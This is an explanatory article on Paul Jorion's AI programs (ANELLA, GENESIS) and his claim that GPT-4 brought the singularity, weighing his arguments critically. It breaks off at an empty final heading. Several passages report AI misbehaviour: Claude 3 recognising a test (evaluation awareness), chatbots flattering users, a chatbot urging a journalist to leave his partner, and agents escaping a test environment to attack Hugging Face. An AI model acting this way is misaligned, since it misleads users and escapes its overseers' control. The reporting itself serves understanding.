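# Paul Jorion on large language models and the singularity

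## Who is Paul Jorion, and what AI systems has Jorion built?

Paul Jorion is a Brussels-born anthropologist and economist who wrote an artificial intelligence program for British Telecom in the late 1980s and later became a critic of financial capitalism. He argues that machines overtook human intelligence on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and he mostly welcomes this.

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a type of program that is trained on very large amounts of text to continue text and that powers ChatGPT. Jorion dates the singularity to GPT-4's release. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technical progress escapes human control.

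Jorion, who turned 80 in 2026, studied under the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud. His early research used algebra to describe kinship systems, the rules that determine who may marry whom in a society. With Gisèle de Meur and Trudeke Vuyk, he worked out the marriage pattern of the Pende, a people of the Congo. He also worked in finance as a pricing specialist and, for a time, as a futures trader at a French investment bank. In 2007, the year before the crash, he published *Vers la crise du capitalisme américain?* ("Toward the Crisis of American Capitalism?"). He has long run a blog, at first mostly about money and now largely about AI, and in 2024 he set out his case about GPT-4 in a short book, *L'avènement de la singularité* ("The Advent of the Singularity").

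### ANELLA

Jorion recounts his entry into AI in L'Écho's *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent* (2024), a 5 March interview with the Belgian newspaper that he republished in English on his site. In 1987 the CNRS, the French national research agency, gave him a post in a computing laboratory for the human sciences. He went to an AI conference in Bordeaux, where an Englishman offered him a job at British Telecom, which was setting up an AI team. The program he wrote there was ANELLA, the Associative Network with Emergent Logical and Learning Abilities. He usually dates it to 1987–90, but in *An alternative neural network representation for conceptual knowledge* (Jorion, 1989), an unpublished conference paper, he places the work more exactly at British Telecom Laboratories in 1988, under a company fellowship.

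Jorion gives two dates for *Principes des systèmes intelligents* ("Principles of Intelligent Systems"), the book that explains the theory. Blog posts such as his *Apprentissage continu* date it to 1989, while *Outline of Principes des systèmes intelligents* (Jorion, 1990) gives the official reference as Masson, Paris, 1990. The formal reference is the better guide to publication, and 1989 may be when he finished the book.

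Jorion (1990), in *Summary in English of PRINCIPES DES SYSTEMES INTELLIGENTS*, sets aside whether anybody is "inside" the machine and holds that people may fairly treat it as intelligent if its sentences are indistinguishable from a person's. The engineering problem is then to generate sentences that are grammatical, plausible, on topic and consistent with one another. Jorion's solution combines a fixed memory network, which stores links between words rather than single words, with affect dynamics, the changing emotional weights that determine which path through the network becomes speech.

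In *Thought as Word Dynamics*, a manuscript from 2000 that develops the model at length, Jorion takes the argument for storing pairs of words from Aristotle. A word alone, such as "violet" or "blue", is neither true nor false, but somebody can assert, deny or care about the two together. Single words are also ambiguous in a way that pairs are not. In the outline of the book, "apple" as a link between Adam and Eve is a different piece of information from "apple" as a link between pear and plum. The manuscript adds the example of the apple of one's eye. On this view, nobody has feelings about apples in general, since feelings depend on which apple is meant.

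To build this into a program, Jorion drew on mathematical objects he had explored in his kinship research. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines between them. AI researchers of the time stored knowledge in "semantic networks", graphs in which each word was a point and each relation a line. Jorion took the dual of such a graph, in which relations become points and words become lines. He called his version the P-graph.

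Jorion's own example starts with four words and three arrows: Rex → dog, dog → pet, dog → mammal. In the dual, each arrow becomes a point, and "dog", the word these pairs share, becomes the line that joins them. It appears twice, from Rex–dog to dog–pet and from Rex–dog to dog–mammal. Rex, pet and mammal are at the loose ends and would drop out, so Jorion adds a dummy arrow at each end to keep them in. Adding a fifth word, Lassie, with an arrow to dog gives "dog" two arrows in and two out, and the dual then contains four copies of the word. In general, a word with *m* arrows in and *n* arrows out appears *m × n* times.

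Jorion counts this copying as a strength. He compares each point to the body of a nerve cell and each copy of a word to a synapse, the junction between cells. In the abstract of his journal article *The elementary units of meaning*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2019, he says people retrieve early-learned words faster because those words have had longer to accumulate copies. Other theories of memory explain the same effect, so it is weak evidence for his.

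Every word-pair also carries an affect value, which represents how strongly the speaker feels the connection and grows with repetition. Jorion's example comes from an early word-association test by the psychiatrist Carl Jung, in which a patient answered "father" with "drunk", presumably because the patient's father was often drunk. According to the outline, a machine feels nothing, so in ANELLA Jorion simulated affect values with numbers that changed as the program conversed.

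Hearing a sentence raises the values of the pairs it touches and of their neighbours, and speaking lowers them. At each fork the program takes the pair that gives the most relief, the "steepest slope", and stops when it reaches a low point with nothing pressing left to say along that path. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose someone asks about Rex, and the question doubles the value of Rex–dog and raises the value of each neighbouring pair by half.

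| Word-pair | At rest | After the question | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex–dog | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| dog–pet | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| dog–mammal | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The walk begins at Rex–dog, and the shared word "dog" links that pair to dog–pet and dog–mammal. Saying dog–pet would relieve 2 units of tension and saying dog–mammal only 1, so the path goes to pet and ends there. The program then turns this skeleton, Rex–dog–pet, into a sentence by adding what Jorion calls coatings, which are "is a", "the", "all", "because" and other small words that hold a sentence together. The result is "Rex is a dog, and a dog is a pet", or "Rex is a pet" for short. The spoken pairs then relax. If the listener approves, the values of those pairs settle slightly above where they began, so the program becomes a little more likely to say the same thing next time. The value of dog–mammal is still raised, so that pair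 may start the next remark. If the resting values of dog–pet and dog–mammal were swapped, as they might be in a zoologist, the same question would produce "Rex is a mammal".

In this rule, Jorion assumes that taking the steepest step at each fork is the quickest way down overall, but it isn't always. A program that looks only one pair ahead will miss a path whose relief comes three pairs later.

The "emergent logical abilities" in ANELLA's name refer to the shortcut from Rex to pet. The program joins two pairs at a common word and leaves that word out, without being given a rule of inference. This works for some chains but fails badly for others. Violets are blue and blue is a colour, but violets are not a colour. To avoid such errors, Jorion separates two kinds of link. "Is a" links run one way and pass properties down, from mammal to dog to Rex. "Has a" links can run both ways, as when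 a dog has a master and the master has a dog, and they pass no properties on. In the P-graph, a two-way link appears as a small loop between two words, so the program can tell the two kinds apart by shape. One module of ANELLA defined an even number as "even is_a number has_a divisor is_a two", which needs both kinds of link.

Jorion's anthropology influenced his programming here. The Nuer of southern Sudan told the ethnographer E. E. Evans-Pritchard that twins are birds, and also that birds are twins. Jorion reads these statements as two-way links, meaning that twins have something of the bird about them and birds something of the twin. Read as one-way "is a" classifications, they would be nonsense. He thinks two-way links are the older form of thought and that one-way classification was a later achievement, largely of the Greeks.

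Jorion argues from the model that speech is automatic and deterministic, and that conscious intention adds nothing to it. He describes a worry as a pit in the emotional landscape into which thoughts keep falling, neurosis as a blocked path, and psychosis as a network broken into pieces. ANELLA can define an even number, but that doesn't establish any of these claims. The program shows that a walk through weighted word-pairs can produce some sensible sentences, and the 1989 paper supports even that with selected examples from the program's working.

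An LLM, by contrast, uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, which training repeatedly adjusted in whatever direction reduced the model's errors. That adjustment is also a descent down a slope, but it happens during training. In ANELLA, the descent is how the program generates its output, and each step passes through a pair of words that a person can read, so anyone can see why the program produced "pet".

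In *A bottom up approach to AI as a more transparent alternative*, a post of June 2023, Jorion makes this readability ANELLA's main selling point. He adds that ANELLA is several orders of magnitude cheaper than LLMs, though close to them in spirit, since both bring out structure already present in a language. The transparency claim holds for five words but is harder to sustain at scale, because by the *m × n* rule a common word with forty links in and forty out would appear 1,600 times. The cost comparison is meaningless until both systems do the same job, and the post names no task on which anyone has compared them. One of the older arguments for the design also no longer holds. In the 2000 manuscript, Jorion wrote that software could not tell the kiwi fruit from the kiwi bird unless it attached affect values to word-pairs, but LLMs now routinely distinguish the two using the surrounding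 words.

### Pribor and Self-Aware Machines

Jorion told L'Écho that his British Telecom work ended in 1990 because the army stopped funding it once the Cold War was over. He left the field for three decades. In 2021, some young Italians with a small laboratory in Milan told him that ANELLA had been revolutionary and suggested a bid for European Union funding. The bid failed. Jorion says that the official in charge did not understand the project and that the money went to hopelessly dated ones. Disappointed applicants often make such complaints, and the EU's account is missing.

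Jorion's blog rescued the project. Manuel Guérin, a French businessman in the oil industry, had been reading it and offered to help. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, they set up a small company in Paris called Pribor. When L'Écho spoke to Jorion in 2024, the company had three people, one of them a researcher. He said that they had recreated ANELLA in full with modern tools and were using it to develop "Self-Aware Machines", an AI built on an understanding of the human psyche rather than on the probability that one word follows another. He also admitted that progress elsewhere in AI had been "quite extraordinary".

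It is less clear what the company has produced since. Jorion's post *Pribor*, which consists of ChatGPT's summary of its conversations with him, describes an immediate plan to build a demonstrator and use it to raise money from the public. This suggests that Pribor could not yet show investors the machine described in L'Écho. Other posts announce components, including one Jorion calls "Combinatorial Magic". He claims it can pack any simple sentence without loss into three short strings of text and a one-byte number, 49 bytes at most. "Rex bites Lassie" and many sentences like it will fit, but the claim doesn't cover the longer sentences that make up most writing. Another post proposes a substitute for attention, the mechanism by which an LLM weighs the words it has already read, that needs less computation. If it worked, it would improve LLMs, even though the company was founded on an alternative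 to them.

### GENESIS and ANELLA-X

On 25 October 2025 Jorion announced GENESIS, the Generative Environment for Novel Emergent Symbolic-Integrative Systems, which was to be a programming language. In *GENESIS (Self-Interpreting Epistemic Agent) I. A Star Is Born!*, he describes a late night at Pribor with a team of five: himself, Jean-Baptiste Auxiètre, and the chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude. ChatGPT supplied the description "post-Turing".

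Two days later came the philosophy. Existing languages, Jorion (2025), in *GENESIS II. The Philosophy Underlying This New Programming Language*, complains, chop every problem into isolated moments because processors run on a clock. GENESIS would replace this with a cycle. A landscape of preferences sets the system in motion, and the system generates rules. The rules collide with the world and with each other, and the program reconciles them in a simpler rule. If the simpler rule also holds in quite different domains, it reshapes the preferences and the cycle begins again. Readers of the ANELLA material will recognise the emotional landscape doing the steering. The post condenses all this into a law:

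ΔMeaning = ΔCompression × ΔCoupling × ΔValence

Compression is how much simpler the new rule is, coupling is how deep a contradiction it resolves, and valence is the pull of the preferences. Only compression has anything like an established measure. The equation multiplies these terms, but it can't be used to calculate anything without units for the other two. The post also contains no code in the new language, which a programmer would look for first.

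Within a month the language was gone. By late November, posts listed on Jorion's English blog describe GENESIS first as a machine that detects the conditions of emergence, then as one that predicts where emergence will occur and in what form. (Emergence is the appearance of order in a whole that its parts do not show separately, such as a flock from birds.) On 29 November, Jorion (2025), in *GENESIS and ANELLA-X are ready*, declared the system finished, with five modules, 3,000 lines of code and a complete test suite passed. The modules are written in Python, a programming language in use since 1991.

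The fullest description dates from the end of January 2026. Jorion, in *PRIBOR*, published what he labels an audit of the code by Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. According to this text GENESIS scores any system, whether a galaxy, a market or a novel, with a function written Jθ. The function combines the energy cost of the system's organisation, the regularity of its patterns, their similarity to known forms, and how well they allow prediction. From these terms comes an efficiency factor, Φθ: roughly, how much predictability the system delivers for what its organisation costs. GENESIS certifies emergence when four conditions hold together:

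- Φθ has crossed a critical threshold.
- Two independent methods of compression find the same core structure.
- The slope of Jθ is close to zero.
- Jθ curves upward in every direction (in technical terms, its Hessian is positive definite).

The last two are the standard test for the bottom of a valley, and any function with a valley will pass it somewhere. Whether the valley has anything to do with emergence depends on how Jθ is built, on the threshold and on the two compression methods, and the post doesn't specify any of these closely enough for a reader to compute a single case. Prediction is supposed to work by watching the landscape as conditions change and noticing when a new valley is about to open. This idea is respectable and has a long history in the study of dynamical systems, but it depends on having the right landscape.

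ANELLA-X is a layer on top of GENESIS. GENESIS evaluates how a system is organised, and ANELLA-X tracks how the system represents itself. ANELLA-X also turns text into graphs of related meanings so that GENESIS can look for the moment a character or a plot takes shape. ANELLA-X keeps little of the 1988 ANELLA, a program meant to talk, beyond the name and the associative network.

The long list of applications includes galaxy rotation, nuclear fusion in metals, stock market bubbles and the training of neural networks. Later French posts go further. In one, Jorion quotes a chatbot telling him that he now has a "universal" GENESIS law of neural response, and another sketches a universe that GENESIS generates.

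Jorion said in November 2025 that GENESIS was not yet a thinking machine, "nor a general-purpose alternative to LLMs". It does not hold conversations or write, and its makers rely on LLMs to design, describe and check it.

The main difficulty is checking. A test suite can confirm that code does what its programmer intended, but not that galaxies behave the way the code assumes. The audit reports no accuracy figures, data sets or comparison with existing methods. Its auditor, Claude, is hardly independent, since Jorion had named it as one of the five members of the team that conceived GENESIS. Chatbots are also inclined to flatter the people they work with, and the audit's praise for "the first complete mathematical system" of its kind reads more like promotion than a code review.

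The closest thing to a measured result is unflattering. In a post titled "For Geeks only: A Day in the Life…", Jorion tells a chatbot that they need to fix a "22% underprediction", that a linear formula has failed, and that one of the terms probably needs a geometric form. He dismisses what the chatbot has called "the honest way". He is plainly joking, at least in part, and it is to his credit that he published the exchange. But reworking a formula until it closes a known gap only makes it fit that case, and it counts as a prediction only if the formula then gets a new case right without further changes.

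No outside evaluation of GENESIS or ANELLA-X has turned up. The original ANELLA has a brief introduction by another author, in Luca Possati's *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2021), which Jorion recommends. In November 2025 Jorion promised a public demonstration within weeks, but none of the later posts filed under GENESIS on his English blog announces one in its title. According to the audit, GENESIS can identify when a neural network stops memorising its training examples and starts to generalise. A fair test of this would be inexpensive. Small networks, which sometimes make that change quite suddenly, take very little computing power to train. Pribor could publish the predicted moment for a hundred of them in advance and let somebody else run the training.

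## Why does Jorion say the singularity has already happened, and does the argument hold?

Jorion made his case in *L'avènement de la singularité*, a 128-page book that the Paris publisher Textuel released on 6 March 2024 with the subtitle "The Human Shaken by Artificial Intelligence". He had earlier announced it on his blog under the title "14 March 2023: The Day Doubt Assailed the Human Race".

Jorion thinks the book came out late. In a comment under Xerfi Canal's *Comprendre la « Singularité »* (2025), a video interview, he says he sent the manuscript to a first publisher on 23 July 2023. He says two prestigious houses in turn accepted it with enthusiasm, then refused it because the subject frightened them, though he concedes that neither put it that way. The July date means Jorion had reached his conclusion within about four months of GPT-4's release, so some of the evidence he offers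 in interviews, such as the behaviour of Claude 3 in March 2024, can't be what persuaded him.

### The argument

Samuel Ribot (2024) drew the plainest statement of it from Jorion in *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent*, an interview of 30 March for Le Télégramme and other French regional papers. People lose control of technological development, Jorion explained, once something exists that is more intelligent than they are and can take decisions. The argument has three premises:

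1. GPT-4 is more intelligent than human beings.
2. A machine more intelligent than human beings can improve itself without them.
3. Once such a machine exists, people no longer control where technology goes.

If all three are true, people lost control on 14 March 2023.

The first premise is vague, since it doesn't specify the tasks at which GPT-4 is more intelligent. The second has a bigger gap. Jorion told L'Écho, "Because the machine is more intelligent, it doesn't need humans to perfect itself." But intelligence alone doesn't enable a machine to improve itself, just as brilliance doesn't enable a person to rewire her own brain. To improve an LLM, somebody has to train it further or train a new one. That takes chips, data, electricity and permission to use them, all of which OpenAI's staff controlled in March 2023. In the third premise, Jorion moves from what a machine can do to what it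 does, but the ability to do something isn't evidence of having done it.

Jorion's argument in the L'Écho interview is also circular. He says that AI surpasses human intelligence "thanks to its ability to programme itself", then immediately says that it can do without humans because it is more intelligent. He is using AI's self-improvement and its superiority to explain each other. A feedback loop could work like that, but he then needs separate evidence that the loop has started.

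### Go

Most of that evidence comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, was trained on games between people and then beat the champions. Jorion told both L'Écho and Ribot that its successor, AlphaZero, learned from the rules alone and beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

Jorion names the wrong program. The score belongs to AlphaGo Zero, which trained against itself for three days and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero*. AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, came some weeks later. It beat AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

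The slip does little harm to the argument, because AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games. Its neural network starts out playing at random. At each turn, a search looks ahead through possible continuations, guided by the network towards the most promising ones, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to favour the moves the search chose and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. The program really does improve itself, without anyone teaching it strategy.

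But Go suits such a loop unusually well. Its rules never change, so the program can play millions of games inside a computer, and the rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming come fairly close to this, since a computer can check a proof or run a test. Finding out whether a new LLM design works, however, can take a long and expensive trial. People also built everything around the loop. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm and supplied 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The program improved its play but did not change the learning algorithm.

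The 100–0 score also doesn't isolate the effect of training without human data. AlphaGo Zero used one neural network instead of its predecessors' two, and it dropped the fast random games they used to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis attribute most of the gain to the new algorithm.

Programs that play far better than humans can still have odd weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically against KataGo, a leading Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently. So even in Jorion's best case, "more intelligent than us" needs qualifying.

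### A pizza, a declaration of love and a rumour

The Claude 3 episode happened more or less as Jorion describes it. Alex Albert, an engineer at Anthropic, ran a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the tester hides one sentence in a mass of unrelated documents and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. The hidden sentence named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the best pizza topping. According to Albert's post, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reproduces, the model found the sentence and added that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention".

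The ability Jorion noticed is real, and researchers now call it "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists the pizza remark as an early example, along with later work in which another Claude model recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their purpose. This matters for safety because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. But the pizza remark gives little support to the first premise. Any attentive reader would find a pizza recommendation strange among essays about programming languages and start-ups, and VentureBeat points out that Claude 3's training data could have included descriptions of this kind of test.

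Jorion also told Ribot about Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who had a long conversation in February 2023 with what Jorion calls an unrestricted version of GPT-4. It ended with the chatbot declaring its love for Roose and urging him to leave his partner. Developers train LLMs on text full of declarations of love, so an unsuitable one is hardly a sign of superior intelligence. The conversation is also weak evidence that people had lost control. Jorion told L'Écho that GPT-4 was so sophisticated that it "had to be restricted", and a company that can restrict its product still has a good deal of control over it.

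The weakest item is Q*, an OpenAI project that was the subject of rumours. By Jorion's account, a journalist asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he could discuss it, and he answered "Not now". Jorion suggested that Q* may have "already gone too far". He thought it might run on a quantum model and be able to break all existing encryption, which would end banking and defence secrecy. But chief executives often decline to discuss unreleased products. Altman would be just as likely to give that answer if Q* were a modest advance or a disappointing one, so his answer doesn't support the story about encryption.

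### The snowball, and a weekend off

Jorion needs a mechanism by which LLMs, rather than Go programs, improve themselves. *L’intelligence artificielle, déjà plus intelligente que l’humain* (2024), Gérald Papy's review in the Belgian news magazine Le Vif, quotes the one he proposes in the book. He argues that GPT-5 will have absorbed every conversation GPT-4 had with its users, who will themselves have been thinking better because GPT-4 gave them a synthesis of data they could never have read. Each generation would therefore learn from people whom the previous one had improved, and the improvement would snowball.

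Chat records are useful training material, but an LLM does not absorb conversations just by having them. Its developers must collect the records, remove what is worthless or private, and train a model on the rest. OpenAI has not published a list of what went into GPT-5, so outsiders cannot check Jorion's claim that "every" conversation did. More importantly, the snowball effect depends on people, who supply the new thoughts and do the training. If Jorion is right about it, he has described machines improving with human help, but his second premise requires them to improve without it.

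In May 2024 he thought he had found more direct evidence in his own behaviour. He explains it in a short video, and *La Singularité* (Jorion, 2025) republished the transcript. He had been working on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one that a computer can solve quickly. He would ask Claude 3 to split itself into a supporter and a devil's advocate, argue with both, send the result to GPT-4, and feed GPT-4's comments back to Claude 3. One weekend he caught himself putting off the next problem because he thought a new GPT was coming and any work he did in the meantime would be wasted. He concluded that humans are "very much out of the race".

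The observation is honest, and many people who work with AI will know the feeling. But it supports only a version of the first premise, that Jorion expected the next model to be better than he was at the job he had in mind. People likewise put off long calculations when a faster computer is due. And OpenAI's employees were making the model he was waiting for.

The work is a fair sample of what these models could do at the time. In *GPT-4, how to rethink the P vs NP conjecture* (2024), Jorion notes that Claude 3 had agreed with him, even as devil's advocate. The series produced no proof either way. It led to a call for a "new paradigm" and to the view that the question is badly posed, because solving a problem and checking a solution are different kinds of process. In *P vs NP*, Jorion prints GPT-4's contribution at length, and it is a list of headings such as "Cross-disciplinary Insights"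 and "Seeking Inspiration".

The same post works through one example, a jigsaw puzzle. Jorion's procedure is to sort the edge pieces, try them against each other, then do the rest. Claude 3 estimates that for *n* pieces this takes at most about *n*² comparisons, and that checking the finished puzzle takes about *n* steps, or one step per pixel. With 1,000 pieces, that makes a million comparisons to solve the puzzle and a thousand steps to check it. But in this branch of mathematics both count as quick, because *n* and *n*² are both polynomials, so the example is an easy problem and can't help settle the question. Claude 3 even calls the solving procedure "polynomial" but doesn't draw this conclusion, as a good computer science undergraduate would have. In hard puzzles, many pieces seem to fit, and the solver learns only hundreds of pieces later that an early choice was wrong, whereas Jorion's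 procedure never has to undo a choice.

### Are LLMs conscious?

Jorion told L'Écho that he believes the machine is already conscious, and that if it isn't, it will be within months or years. His view draws on a theory he published in 1999 in the anthropology journal *L'Homme*, in an article whose title refers to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for shuffling symbols, and concluded that a computer could likewise produce the right words without understanding them.

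In the abstract of his preprint *Le secret de la chambre chinoise*, Jorion (1997) writes that consciousness cannot decide anything. The body decides and acts. Language then allows people to tell a story that justifies what they did, and consciousness affects only the feelings of the speaker and the listener. In *How I discovered the mechanism of consciousness … in 1999*, he quotes with approval a summary that traces the existence of consciousness to memory. In this account, the five senses deliver their signals separately, the brain has to make them simultaneous before it can store a memory, and consciousness is a by-product of this process.

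The empirical support comes from the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who, according to the summary, showed that an intention reaches consciousness half a second after the action it is supposed to have caused. This overstates Libet's finding. In his best-known experiment, people became aware of wanting to move a few tenths of a second after the relevant brain activity had begun, but before the hand moved, and he thought this left them time to cancel the movement. In 2025 Jorion renamed his account Cross-Flow Resonance Theory, and he now describes it as "later proven correct". Whether or not the theory is correct, it is hard to reconcile with his view of LLMs, because GPT-4 does not have five streams of sensation to synchronise and its network stores no memories as it runs. Taken literally, the theory suggests that an LLM is *not* conscious.

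The theory helps him in one respect, because if human speech is automatic, as he also argues from ANELLA, nobody can dismiss a machine merely because its speech is automatic. But if consciousness doesn't choose our words, fluent words are poor evidence of consciousness, in a machine or in anyone else. A reply to a reader beneath the L'Écho interview on Jorion's site makes a different argument, that LLMs acquired language at an adult human level and so "went straight to higher order consciousness" without the sensory kind that came first in evolution. The evidence it gives is the higher-order consciousness of LLMs, which is the point in dispute.

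L'Écho put to Jorion an objection from Luc de Brabandere, a Belgian mathematician and philosopher of business. De Brabandere holds that a computer can simulate discomfort but cannot feel it. He says it remains a pile of metal and plastic however well it imitates emotion, and will never come up with a good title for a novel. Jorion answered that all this was true until GPT-4. A reader of his blog had posted a poem by Jacques Prévert as something no machine could match. Jorion explained to the machine how Prévert did it, and he said its third attempt was better than Prévert's poem.

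Jorion may well be right about novel titles, and de Brabandere was rash to rest any of his argument on them. But the poem doesn't answer the main objection, because someone who thinks that computers imitate feeling will see a better poem as a better imitation. The test is also weak because Jorion coached the machine, allowed it three attempts and judged the result himself. He could easily have shown both poems unsigned to people who don't know Prévert. De Brabandere's own argument is incomplete too, because a brain is a pile of cells, and he needs to explain why cells can feel and metal can't. Le Vif also contrasts Jorion with the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven, whose *L'Esprit artificiel* appeared in the same season. Enthoven rejects machine consciousness outright, though the magazine doesn't give his reasons.

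### How the press received the book

The press was friendly and asked few hard questions. Ribot's introduction calls the book "dazzling" and does not comment on the Go score or the Q* story. L'Écho raised de Brabandere's objection but did not pursue it. In Le Vif, Papy observed that the European Parliament had just adopted its AI Act while Jorion was doubting that anyone could still control the technology. He found Jorion very enthusiastic and little troubled by the dangers. Jorion expects that people may turn to empathy and mutual help once they are no longer the cleverest beings, and Papy ended by asking, apparently with irony, why anyone should worry if that is what AI promises. Jorion's relief is sincere, however. He told Ribot that he had thought all was lost for humanity until GPT-4 appeared, and then told himself that "the cavalry has arrived!"

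A detailed critical review of the book is hard to find. The one Jorion posted himself, *A review of « L'avènement de la Singularité »* (2024), is a conversation between two synthetic voices from Google's NotebookLM. The closest academic work in French is Leroux and Larivée's *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (February 2026), which discusses the singularity in general. They accuse its promoters of using scientific language to make guesses about the future seem true. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Jorion, because he says the singularity happened on a specific day in the past, which makes his claim easier to check than most.

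### The claim in 2026

On 25 July 2026 a podcast released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that agents built on its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk agreed with Altman. Altman's statement gives Jorion only limited support, because Altman places the singularity in the present, more than three years after GPT-4. He also means a gradual change during which people stay in charge and daily life feels normal, whereas Jorion defines the singularity by the loss of control.

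Critics answered within days. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, used the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. They think today's systems do neither. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. There is also no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could overtake people, since it is far ahead at some tasks and very poor at others.

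The remark about a ladder is a good reply to Jorion's first premise as he words it. A weaker version, that machines are better than nearly everyone at many difficult tasks, is still defensible, and is much easier to defend now than in 2023. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a $1 million prize. This contrasts sharply with Jorion's jigsaw puzzle from two and a half years earlier. However, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the 10,000 agents that found the solution worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also notes that the paper credits people and models working together.

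An AI that is better than people at mathematics may still need people in order to improve. On that question, the argument about fixed weights proves less than Riemer and Peter suppose. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI that then does the same again, doesn't need a model to edit itself, because each model can write code and training data for its successor. Riemer and Peter grant that models already do some of this, inside a process that people start and run. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is more dismissive. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper Libération, he attacks an argument made by Geoffrey Hinton, whom Jorion cites in support. Hinton argues that if many copies of an artificial brain run and pool what they learn, growth becomes exponential. Jordan says that none of the steps is credible, but he doesn't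 argue against them one by one. Running many copies looks like ordinary practice now that 10,000 agents have worked together on one theorem.

Google DeepMind has measured how much of the loop still depends on people. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and it attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

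The two statements are partly compatible, since AI can do much of the work while people remain necessary to it. They are harder to reconcile on what caused the gains, and Kavukcuoglu had new releases to promote. The 88% is a crude measure, because a one-line instruction counts as much as a decisive idea, but it measures the right thing. If that share fell towards zero while the capability index started rising faster, Jorion's second premise would begin to look true of DeepMind. By October 2026, three and a half years after the date he gives, neither had happened.

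## Does Jorion think AI threatens humanity, and can it be controlled?

Jorion has long expected humanity to come to a bad end, but he doesn't present AI as the cause. In 2016 he thought people would destroy themselves within a few generations and leave their machines behind. In 2024 he hoped the machines would save them. By 2026 he feared that AI would lose interest in people and had concluded that they could not expect to control it.

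### Two or three generations

In 2016 Fayard published Jorion's *Le dernier qui s'en va éteint la lumière* ("The Last One to Leave Turns Out the Light"), subtitled "Essay on the Extinction of Humanity". Jorion explained the book in an interview that the French HuffPost ran on 4 April (Belmont 2016, *Nous avons lancé le processus de deuil de notre propre espèce*). He said humanity had two or three generations left and that people no longer controlled the environment, finance or the automation of society.

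Jorion said people were consuming resources 1.6 times as fast as the Earth renews them. He expected warming of 3 or 4 degrees because, he said, governments are good at signing treaties but never carry them out. That is an overstatement, since they did carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He thought finance made matters worse because the welfare state depends on growth, which is pursued without regard to pollution. He said people who think a bicycle and a vegetable plot will be enough are in denial, and he wanted massive investment and a collective effort that would put everybody to work on one worldwide goal.

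Jorion argued that machines can make the stock exchange less stable because they make fewer errors than human traders. In his view, the traders' errors used to cancel one another out and so held the system together, and without them the system can rush on with no one slowing it down. The "flash crash" of May 2010 suggests that machines can also all make the same mistake at once. Automated selling helped to drive down American share prices, which fell and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

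He also noticed that astronomers had begun to look for extinct civilisations that had left intelligent machines behind, and he took this as a sign that people were already mourning their own species. He rejected the transhumanist hope of living on inside the machines, saying, "I believe in robots, not cyborgs." He forecast a massive fall in population and, probably, a nuclear war for 2100. That falls short of extinction, and 2100 is already about three generations from 2016.

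Two years later, machines had become central to Jorion's argument. In *“Who were We?”, forthcoming at Fayard in May 2018*, he calls the replacement of people by their machines the most optimistic of the plausible scenarios. He says it would be an extraordinary feat, since no other species has extended life into technology, but "such an evolution would do it without us". The abstract ends by calling for a team of people who refuse to be replaced and who would combine what Chinese and Western thought have each discovered about survival.

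### The cavalry

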